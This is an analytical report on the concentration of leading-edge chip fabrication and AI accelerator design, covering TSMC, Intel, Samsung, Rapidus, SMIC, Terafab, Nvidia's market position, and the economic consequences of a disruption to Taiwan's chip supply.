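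One TSMC fab in Arizona is in volume production so far. It makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. Apple's Tim Cook said that the site should produce more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. TSMC's methods evidently work in Arizona, at least on a process that its engineers had already mastered in Taiwan. The table compares when volume production started in Taiwan and Arizona.

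| Process | Taiwan | Arizona | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2 years |
| 3 nm | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Almost 5 years |
| 2 nm | End of 2025 | 2028–2030 (planned) | 2 to 5 years |

TSMC moved the start of the 3 nm fab forward from 2028 at the urging of American customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC accelerates second Arizona fab production to 2027 amid US demand*. The range for 2 nm comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* (April 2025). TSMC has since said it would begin installing equipment in that fab in 2026, so the earlier part of the range looks more likely. Some delay would remain even if construction went perfectly, because TSMC wants each new process near its researchers and a Taiwanese rule keeps the newest one on the island. The proposed Texas site would not open until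 2031, and the filing does not commit TSMC to build it.

Production abroad costs more, but TSMC can afford it with a gross margin of 66%. TSMC (2025) reported that overseas fabs, mainly Arizona, reduced that margin by slightly more than one percentage point in the second quarter of 2025. The reduction for 2026 is nearly two points, and the company expects three to four in later years, according to NOWnews. The American subsidiary's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million in a single quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Washington has also awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, enough to pay for roughly a fifth to a quarter of one 2 nm module, and up to $5 billion in loans.

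Suppliers have followed TSMC to Phoenix, and the city now has its first direct flights to Asia, so part of the Hsinchu cluster can be reproduced elsewhere. But Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Although Kung has a political interest in that forecast, the 13 plants in development in Taiwan make it plausible.

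Building fabs in Arizona spreads production geographically but doesn't change who owns it. If all ten fabs open, the same managers will still set prices, allocate capacity and decide which process each fab runs.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel, whose shareholders include the American government, is trying to become a second owner of leading-edge capacity for outside customers. Its schedule now looks competitive with that of TSMC, which plans to start its A14 process in 2028. Volume production on Intel's next process, 14A, should begin the same year, a year earlier than Intel had planned, according to Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (2026).

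Intel's foundry business lost $2.09 billion on revenue of $5.77 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down from a loss of $3.17 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Intel stock falls 2.85%*. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reported a slightly smaller loss for the third quarter. Intel can keep going because its processor business makes money and gives its fabs chips to produce. Few newcomers would have either advantage.

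Intel's last step in rebuilding its foundry business was to win outside customers. On 18 November 2026, after five years of trying to rebuild that business, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first one for 18A, without naming it. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that the contract is for 18A-P, an improved version. That version had only reached "risk production", the trial runs a manufacturer makes before it has fully qualified a process. One customer isn't enough to establish a foundry business, but the deal shows that a company can win some trust from outside customers while selling its own chips.

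Samsung's case suggests that money is not the main obstacle. The memory boom has made the company very rich, and it began 3 nm production in June 2022, some months before TSMC. Yet it has only 5.9% of the foundry market. The usual explanation is low yields on its newest processes. Customers who worry about yield place small orders, which slows the learning that would raise it.

AI orders may give Samsung a way out of this circle. It has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's next AI chip, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*. It also makes the LPU, an Nvidia chip for running AI models, whose design Nvidia acquired from outside the company. But Samsung may not keep the Nvidia work. When an analyst raised it in April, Wei replied that TSMC was already working with its customers on the next LPU.

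### Rapidus and SMIC

Japan's Rapidus is trying to avoid years of catching up by buying knowledge. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and the Japanese government has paid most of the costs. Rapidus licensed a 2 nm process from IBM, sent engineers to New York to learn it, and made its first working 2 nm transistors on a pilot line in Hokkaido in July 2025. It aims for volume production in 2027, about two years after TSMC.

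A working transistor shows that the process is sound but gives little indication of yield on large dies. IBM cannot supply that experience, because it sold its fabs in 2015 and has never made 2 nm chips in volume. Rapidus will have to gain it by filling customers' orders, and it has no chips of its own to keep the fab busy in the meantime. It relies more heavily than any other challenger on continued government funding.

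China's SMIC, by contrast, has plenty of customers and practice but no EUV machines, because of export controls. It has still gone further than many Western analysts expected. A Huawei phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor went on sale in 2023, about five years after TSMC began making 7 nm chips. By late 2025 SMIC was making a denser successor, also without EUV.

The yield formula helps explain why phone chips came before accelerators. SMIC's repeated exposures add processing steps, and each step can add defects. At an illustrative 0.5 defects per cm², a 1 cm² phone chip would yield 61%, but an 8 cm² accelerator die would yield under 2%. Designers can partly offset this with smaller dies or more spare blocks. SMIC can therefore make accelerators, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers than TSMC could from the same number of wafers. With a protected market and patient state support, it can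 bear that cost for a long time.

### Terafab

Elon Musk announced Terafab in March 2026, saying existing chipmakers could not expand fast enough for his companies. "We either build the TeraFab, or we don't have the chips", he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. The projected price has since risen to between $55 billion and $119 billion in planning documents. The first phase, in Grimes County, Texas, will cost $16.8 billion, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), which also reports the planning range.

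Even $119 billion, the top of that range, is far too little for the stated goal. Musk wants a million wafer starts a month, or about 70% of TSMC's entire output, according to HotHardware's *Elon Musk Says Terafab Mega AI Chip Factory Will Be The Largest*. At $25–35 billion for each module of 20,000 wafers a month, that would take fifty modules and $1.25–1.75 trillion. $119 billion would buy fewer than five. Some of the wafers would be memory, which may cost less to make, but the savings could hardly make up a more than tenfold shortfall.

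The dates are also optimistic. Musk hopes for a test chip from a smaller research fab in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, with what he called "big error bars". In December 2026 county officials were still reviewing permits, and the construction window runs to the end of 2028, according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*. By Wei's rule of thumb, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. A fab started in December 2026 would therefore reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

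Unlike Rapidus, Terafab has a guaranteed customer, because Musk's own companies need huge numbers of chips. But it still needs a manufacturing process and people who know how to run one. It plans to use Intel's 14A, and Tesla has been recruiting engineers in Taiwan. TSMC could supply both, but Wei's condition that TSMC run any fab involved conflicts with Musk's offer to sublet only part of the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. Both men seem to value operating the fab more than owning the building.

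### What money and time can change

Governments, memory companies and Musk can all find the $30 billion a plant costs, but a challenger has to find it again for each generation, and most subsidies so far have been one-off. A supplier cluster takes longer, but it forms wherever someone builds enough fabs, as happened in Phoenix. Japan and the United States have already chosen to provide the kind of state backing TSMC had in 1987.

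Chipmakers build skill and improve yields only by running wafers, which takes time as well as money. Licensing technology and hiring experienced staff can shorten the process. The most reliable help is a large customer base willing to accept poor yields for several years, such as Intel's processor business or China's protected market. Earning customers' trust takes longer still, because they judge a foundry by the chips it has already delivered. The experience of Intel and Samsung suggests that a well-funded challenger would need five to ten years to win a substantial share of the most demanding orders. A challenger in EUV machines would probably need longer.

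TSMC can open new sites much faster because it brings its process, engineers and customers to each one. Its first Arizona fab went from announcement to volume production in under five years, about as long as Intel needed to find one outside customer for 18A. Governments that want fabs in more countries can therefore get them soonest from TSMC, but each one adds to the share of the world's advanced chips that depends on one company.

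## Why accelerator design stays with so few firms

A company can design AI accelerators without owning a fab. It can license parts of the design, rent the design software, hire engineers and pay TSMC to make the wafers. Designing a leading-edge chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the price of a fab. Yet Nvidia and Google together supplied about 88% of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped in the second quarter of 2026. A newcomer with a good chip still has to win customers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips, link thousands of its own chips into one machine, release a new design almost every year, and obtain memory and packaging that larger firms have ordered years ahead.

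### Shares by revenue, computing power and units

Nvidia's share ranges from a third to four-fifths, depending on the measure and the year. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power major designers shipped from April to June 2026, and Google for 25.4%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists only four other designers in the dataset, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, so they share the remaining 12%. The dataset omits chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which slightly overstates everyone else's share. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium.

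These shares give an HHI of about 4,600, equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal-sized firms and a little above the score for high-bandwidth memory. The 86% share that Akimitsu cites would imply a much higher score.

Nvidia's share is larger when measured by revenue. Its data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Broadcom's AI chips brought in $16.7 billion in the quarter to August, and AMD's data-centre business $8.5 billion in the quarter to September. Nvidia had about 78% of this combined revenue. Some of the gap between 78% and 62.5% comes from prices. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so it charges about four times what its products cost to make, while Google pays Broadcom for help with a chip that Google uses or rents out. The revenue figures also include some products other than accelerators, such as AMD's server processors.

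DIGITIMES expects accelerator shipments to rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027, and Nvidia's share of units to fall to 33.1% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES's growth rates for Nvidia and Google imply unit shares of about 49% and 22% in 2026.

| Designer | Revenue of three firms, mid-2026 | Computing power, April–June 2026 | Units, 2026 | Units, 2027 (forecast) |
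|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 78% | 62.5% | about 49% | 33% |
| Google (TPU) | counted under Broadcom | 25.4% | about 22% | at least 31% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | not included | part of the other 12% | no figure | about 12% |
| AMD | 7% | part of the other 12% | no figure | no figure |
| Broadcom (custom designs) | 15% | counted under its customers | counted under its customers | counted under its customers |
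| Huawei (Ascend) | not included | part of the other 12% | 28% in China, first half | no figure |

Huawei's 28% share covers China alone. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators there in the first half of 2026 and 678,000 from Nvidia, a 34% share, according to Mediafax's *SUA au încercat să oprească avansul tehnologic al Chinei*. At that pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million in the year, or about 7% of DIGITIMES' world total. Its share of computing power is probably lower, since SMIC makes Huawei's chips on an older process.

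A company can lose share of units without losing share of revenue. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship 11.7% more GPUs in 2027, while Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, as Tom's Hardware reports. Both forecasts can be right only if revenue per GPU rises by more than half. That is possible, because Nvidia plans to raise prices and sells more processors and networking with each GPU, but one of the forecasts may be wrong.

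### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Nvidia released it in 2007 so that scientists could use its chips, which then mostly drew video-game graphics, for other calculations. It includes an extended form of the C++ programming language, a compiler, and libraries of ready-made routines for operations such as multiplying matrices. Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They work in PyTorch, a framework that Meta's engineers created, and PyTorch calls CUDA routines underneath.

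Nvidia supports CUDA only on its own GPUs. A developer who switches to another maker's chip has to replace any routines missing from that maker's libraries, tune the replacements for speed, and check that the model still gives the right answers. AMD reduces this work by offering a programming interface that closely copies CUDA's, while Google's TPUs need a different compiler. Changing the code is only part of the work of switching. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers also adapt their data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to one supplier's products.

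Most of the cost of switching to a rival's chip doesn't depend on how many chips the customer buys. If the move takes $25 million of engineers' time and the rival's chip saves $10,000 per unit, the customer breaks even at 2,500 chips. A cloud company that installs a million accelerators recovers the cost almost at once, while a university with a hundred never does. This is probably why the largest buyers switched first.

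AI may be removing much of this barrier. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that an unnamed AI developer told JPMorgan it now takes three days to get models running on AMD's GPUs, down from six to twelve months a year earlier, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is only one developer's account, and running a finished model is easier than training a new one. But other developers can use the same coding models, so they should see savings too. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest expects CUDA to protect Nvidia less than it did. He puts Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' agreements for future computing at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

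Nvidia is also extending its software business. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download open AI models, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). Nvidia presents the purchase as a way to make AI more open, but it would also give Nvidia control of a site that developers for rival chips depend on.

### Joining thousands of chips

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results at every step. If one chip would need time W for all the calculation in a step, N chips share it equally, and exchanging results takes time C, the step takes

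T = W/N + C

Suppose the calculation for one step would take a single Nvidia chip 10 seconds (W), and communication between chips adds 2 milliseconds (C) however many chips share the work. With 1,000 chips, the step takes 10 + 2 = 12 milliseconds. With 5,000 chips, it takes 2 + 2 = 4 milliseconds, and the chips spend half that time waiting. If a rival's chips calculate just as fast but have links half as fast, the step takes 14 milliseconds with 1,000 chips, which is 17% longer than Nvidia's. With 5,000 chips it takes 6 milliseconds, or 50% longer. Engineers can reduce the waiting by having chips calculate and communicate at the same time, but fast links still matter more as the number of chips grows.

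Nvidia designs the links between processors as well as the processors themselves. Its NVLink connections join the 72 GPUs in a rack, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, an Israeli company that made networking equipment, which connects the racks. Nvidia describes Rubin as a platform of six new chips, so a start-up that copied only the GPU would still have much of the work to do.

An accelerator designer can buy some of the networking hardware it needs from Broadcom, which in March 2026 began volume production of the first Ethernet switch chip to carry 102.4 terabits per second. Another Broadcom chip can connect more than a million accelerators across several data centres. Nvidia did not expect its competing switch in volume until the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). AMD now sells a rack of 72 GPUs, as Nvidia does, and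 AMD came out ahead of Nvidia at running models in a comparison in JPMorgan's report that covered processing, memory and communication. Linking accelerators is still a barrier for start-ups, but only a small one for AMD and Google.

In China, good links between chips can partly make up for their weaker performance. IDC's analysts see competition there moving from single accelerators to whole clusters, which helps firms such as Huawei that can supply complete systems.

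### A new design almost every year

Nvidia released Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. A new accelerator usually takes two years or more from first plans to shipment, so a competitor has to aim at an Nvidia product that does not exist yet. Nvidia says that Rubin cuts the cost of generating text by up to ten times compared with Blackwell. Even if customers see only a threefold cut, a chip that matched Blackwell's performance but arrived alongside Rubin would have to cost about a third as much as Blackwell to own and run in order to compete.

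Nvidia also has the advantage of spreading the cost of this work over large sales. Its operating expenses, mostly research and development, came to $8.4 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. That was 9% of its revenue and about equal to the revenue of AMD's whole data-centre business in the following quarter.

Accelerator design, like a fab, has a large fixed cost that favours the biggest seller, but the sums are much smaller. A firm can also recover more easily from a bad design than from a bad manufacturing process, because it can try again with the next chip at the same foundry and has no idle factory to pay for.

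### Orders for memory and packaging

Nvidia's lead in design also gives it a claim on other companies' production. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion by late October. Between late July and late October, the portion for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 rose from $87 billion to $203 billion, about six times what AMD's data-centre business would earn in a year at its current rate.

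Nvidia's high margins on its chips give it the cash and credit to order years ahead. Suppliers that are wary of overbuilding will expand for a customer that has already committed to buy, and they reserve the added capacity for that customer. Kinsus, for example, is to increase the substrate capacity it holds for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nvidia also has an agreement worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that it may pay suppliers in advance. This leaves less capacity for smaller designers, so they can't deliver as many chips even if customers prefer them. Some of those customers buy from Nvidia instead, and the revenue pays for its next round of orders.

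Shortages make early orders more valuable. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects memory to stay in short supply until early 2028, CIO Dive reports, and said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, according to Manufacturing Dive. A firm with a 75% margin can absorb such increases for a while, unlike a start-up selling near cost.

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control of a scarce input to keep competitors from getting it. Nvidia's orders can keep supplies from competitors even if that isn't their purpose, since Nvidia could sell more chips than it can make and can use the supplies itself. Some of the capacity would not exist without Nvidia's money. Nvidia does not publish how its commitments divide between memory, wafers and packaging, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the world's HBM it has reserved.

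Google does the same on a smaller scale. Yao Chia-yang, an analyst at DIGITIMES, says that Google orders enough to reserve Taiwanese wafers, packaging and substrates through Broadcom and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have had more trouble with design or supply. AMD agreed in March 2026 to work with Samsung on next-generation memory. These arrangements probably do more to protect the two or three largest designers from smaller competitors than to protect Nvidia from Google.

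Nvidia is also securing demand in advance. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The campus will contain only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom but will have to run it elsewhere.

### Is design easier to enter than fabrication?

New firms enter chip design more often than manufacturing. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, while no newcomer has joined the three leading-edge manufacturers for many years. A designer can also buy most of the skills it lacks from Broadcom, MediaTek and smaller Taiwanese design-service firms such as Alchip and Global Unichip. A new foundry such as Rapidus, however, has to learn for itself how to get good yields.

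Winning a large share is much harder. Google began using its first TPU in 2015 and took about eleven years to reach a quarter of the computing power shipped. It also had advantages that few of the 150 companies share: a huge need for accelerators in its own services, its own software, and enough money to continue while the chips improved. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company by the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Intel has sold few AI accelerators, despite decades of experience designing chips.

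Even successful designers still buy from Nvidia. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out Trainium chips, plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs. Its customers may have software that needs CUDA, and accelerators are so scarce that it has reason to take whatever it can get. Google's cloud business also offers Nvidia's Rubin systems. Design is easier to enter than fabrication for a handful of very rich companies, but a start-up that can easily begin designing chips will find it very hard to do so on a large scale.

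New chip designers do little to reduce the dependence on TSMC, because nearly all the main designers use it. Huawei is the main exception, and it relies on SMIC only because American rules keep it out of TSMC's fabs. If Google takes ten percentage points of the market from Nvidia, the HHI for designers falls, but the HHI for foundries hardly changes, because the orders move from one TSMC customer to another. More designers may even lengthen the wait for TSMC's capacity. Investors have asked whether TSMC could replace lost Nvidia orders with orders from other designers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026). It very likely could as long as it is turning customers away.

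### The crisis at Nvidia in late 2026

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. The New York Times had reported on his personal relationships, including one with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. China denies this, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. He had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993 and had no clear successor (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). Colette Kress took over temporarily.

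When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO, its shares fell more than 12% in early trading, a loss of about $500 billion, while AMD's rose 2% and Broadcom's 5%. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, thought Nvidia's product plans were safe for several years but saw a risk in execution, because Huang had coordinated a very complicated system in which parts were scarce. If Feldman is right, some of Nvidia's access to memory and packaging depended on Huang's dealings with suppliers.

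President Donald Trump called for Huang's return, and Vice President JD Vance took up the case with the board. On 17 November Kress said that the board would not reinstate him. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to do so, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). The directors explained the reversal by saying that Huang had been candid with them and that officials had satisfied them that his return posed no security risk. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huang denies that the president put pressure on the board.

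Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, adding roughly $950 billion to its value. Part of the rise came from a wider rally, but investors evidently thought the company was worth far more with Huang in charge. It is harder to judge whether its operations depend on him as heavily. He was away for only eleven days, and during that time Nvidia announced new agreements with suppliers. The record results it published on 17 November covered a quarter that had ended before he left.

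Congress then questioned Huang twice, for almost twelve hours in private on 1 December and before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any or broken export law, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. Lawmakers suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company where the businesswoman was an executive, was involved. Huang said Nvidia had found no evidence of this but was still investigating. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department has restricted American exports to it.

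Huang was still chief executive on 5 December. The day before, Trump told reporters he had seen nothing that should force Huang out, AP reports. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, and some senators also want to question Nvidia's directors, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings after his party takes control of Congress in January, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

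## What the loss of Taiwan's chip output would do, and whether dependence deters war

Almost every designer of AI accelerators depends on TSMC, and TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, an island with frequent earthquakes that imports nearly all its fuel. China claims Taiwan as its territory and refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight to prevent that. A war would cut China off from Taiwan's chips too, so some people expect the chips to deter an attack, an idea called the silicon shield. How well this deterrent works depends partly on how much China and other countries would lose, and for how long.

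### How long production would stop

The table gives rough estimates for four kinds of interruption. The time needed to recover depends mainly on whether the fabs survive.

| Cause | Why production stops | Length of the stoppage | What could restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Shaken machines, power cuts | Days to weeks | Nearly everything |
| Loss of imported energy | Too little electricity | Until fuel arrives, then weeks or months | Nearly everything |
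| Air and sea blockade | No exports, and no fuel, chemicals or parts | Until the blockade ends, then months | Nearly everything, if the fabs stay intact |
| Invasion | Damage, missing staff, sanctions | Years | Possibly very little |

Taiwan's fabs have recovered quickly from recent earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running within ten hours and all of them within three days, though it had to scrap some wafers. The 1999 earthquake cut power to Hsinchu and stopped fabs there for roughly one to two weeks. A strong earthquake directly under one of the clusters could do much more damage, but Hsinchu and Tainan are about 200 km apart, so a single earthquake is unlikely to wreck both.

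Energy is a more serious weakness. Natural gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, and the island stores only about eleven days' supply. Even a brief power cut can ruin the wafers in a fab. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

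The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which began at the end of February 2026, was a partial test of how Taiwan would cope with a blockade. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas through it. In July, TSMC still raised its forecast for that year's sales growth to more than 40%. Taiwan can apparently cope with losing one large supplier as long as ships from other countries keep arriving, but a blockade would stop those too.

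Chips leave Taiwan by air, so China would have to stop planes as well as ships to cut off exports. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), describes a scenario in which China declares a customs inspection regime and requires planes to stop on the mainland first. Chip users' inventories would run out within weeks. If the fabs had stood idle for lack of supplies, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended.

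An invasion could destroy Taiwan's fabs or stop them from operating. Many military targets are close to them, so even precise strikes could hit them by accident. Cyberattacks could cut their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. C. C. Wei's rule of thumb is that a new fab needs three to five years to reach full production. ASML makes so few EUV machines that replacing most of Taiwan's advanced capacity would probably take much longer.

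### What it would cost

In the best-known estimate, published in January 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* describes the two scenarios Bloomberg modelled, an invasion that draws in the United States and a blockade that cuts off Taiwan's trade. According to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, the economists saw some comfort in the result because such a high cost gives every side a strong reason to avoid war.

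The February 2026 report estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year. The table shows the change in gross domestic product (GDP) in the report's three harmful scenarios.

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | −40% |
| Air and sea blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −12.5% |
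| Higher tension without a major crisis | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | no figure |

Bloomberg considers higher tension the most likely of its five scenarios, which also include no change and lasting peace. In a war, South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%, because both are close to the fighting and depend on the electronics trade.

Bloomberg published further figures in June 2026. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports that the European Union would lose about $2 trillion. The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU* adds that Germany's economy would shrink by around 14% and the world's by "more than 8%", slightly less than the February estimate. The article does not explain the change.

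The economists first estimated how much production would be lost for lack of chips. Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. In the blockade scenario, they assumed that the industries using those chips would cut production by about the same shares, 60% for advanced electronics such as smartphones and 30% for cars and home electronics. In a war, China would also withhold its own chips, and fabs elsewhere would run short of materials and packaging, so production outside China would fall by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home electronics. They then added the effects of lost trade and falling financial markets. For the war scenario, they assumed that all trade between the United States and China would stop.

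Bloomberg does not say exactly what share of the loss comes from chips, only that they cause most of the damage in a blockade. Its inputs allow a rough check. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's output, so if their production falls by 30–60%, the direct loss is between

5.3% × 0.30 ≈ 1.6% and 5.3% × 0.60 ≈ 3.2%

of world output. That is 30–60% of the total cost of the blockade. The shortage also hurts other industries, such as steelmakers that supply idle car plants, so chips probably account for more than half of the total.

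In a war, missing chips would directly account for at most 4 percentage points (5.3% × 0.75) of the 9.6% loss in world output. Some of those chips would have come from China rather than Taiwan. The split can't be made more exact because the economists counted only the larger loss when an industry faced both a chip shortage and lost exports.

The estimates depend heavily on how well manufacturers could manage with fewer chips. They might save scarce chips for their most valuable products, which would reduce the loss. But a car cannot be finished if it lacks even one irreplaceable chip. Bloomberg estimates that the world would lose more than 15% of its GDP if every chip-dependent industry stopped completely during a war.

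A confidential 2022 analysis for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that losing Taiwan's chip supply alone would cut American economic output by 11% and China's by 16%, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The American figure is well above the 6.6% that Bloomberg expects from an entire war. Outsiders can't examine the analysis's assumptions, and the association was campaigning for chip subsidies at the time.

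Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimates that companies relying on Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue in a blockade, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. The firm warns that crucial data on chip supply chains is not public. The estimate also isn't directly comparable with GDP, because adding up companies' revenues counts some output twice. A phone maker's revenue, for example, includes what it paid for parts.

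Economists also disagree on whether a Taiwan crisis would be worse than the Hormuz closure. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that it would, because chips are harder to stockpile or replace than oil. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) finds the opposite for shipping. In its model, closing Hormuz costs about 2.8% of world GDP, while closing the Malacca and Korea straits and the sea corridor between Taiwan and the Philippines costs about 0.4% in total.

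The figure is probably low mainly because Taiwan's chips travel by air and the model does not include a halt to flights. The model also treats goods from different sellers in the same industry as interchangeable, so a buyer that loses a TSMC processor can partly replace it with other electronics, which is rarely possible in practice. A shipping crisis near Taiwan might do the world fairly little harm if the fabs kept running and cargo planes kept flying, but the much larger losses Bloomberg estimates would require the chip supply to stop.

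All of Bloomberg's figures cover one year. Its economists think a blockade would probably end well before then, so the blockade estimate is likely too high. They think a war could last a few months, but the war estimate leaves out the later years when the world would be rebuilding ruined fabs.

GDP is also a poor measure of the effect on AI. Existing AI services could continue on accelerators already in data centres, but companies could add very little computing power until other fabs expanded. Investors have bet heavily on growth in computing power. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026, while its twenty largest had been worth about $7.4 trillion two years earlier. Bloomberg warns that a crisis could cause a larger market crash than its model implies.

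### Why captured fabs would be hard to run

China might try to take the fabs intact. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) reports that Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) calls the fabs a "hollow prize". Even if the fabs escaped damage, China would have trouble keeping TSMC's engineers, and much of their skill is not written down. The fabs would also lose their foreign supplies. EUV machines need parts and service from ASML, and the light-sensitive coatings for the finest layers come mainly from Japan.

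ASML can also switch off its EUV machines remotely, as Bloomberg reported in May 2024, and the Dutch government has rehearsed doing so. McKinney, a scholar at the US Air Force's Air War College, points out that China could cut the fifteen undersea cables connecting Taiwan to the internet before anyone sent the command, and Taiwan's satellite links are limited and easy to jam.

McKinney also doubts that the fabs would stay idle forever. Chinese engineers have got more out of older lithography machines than many foreigners expected, and they might eventually do the same with captured ones. They would probably succeed first with Taiwan's older fabs, since China already makes similar chips. Getting the 2 nm lines running without ASML would be much harder and could take many years. China would still deny those chips to other countries in the meantime.

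### The silicon shield, premise by premise

McKinney traces the term to a 2000 newspaper article by Craig Addison, which compared Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil, a resource that the United States would intervene to protect. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* describes two ways in which the chips might deter China. It could fear losing its own supply, or it could fear a war with countries that want to save theirs. The full argument rests on four premises:

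1. Beijing needs Taiwan's chips.
2. A war would destroy the supply.
3. Beijing gives that loss a lot of weight.
4. Other countries would defend Taiwan to protect the supply.

The shield could still work if one of these were false. For example, China might stop needing the chips but still hold back for fear of fighting the United States.

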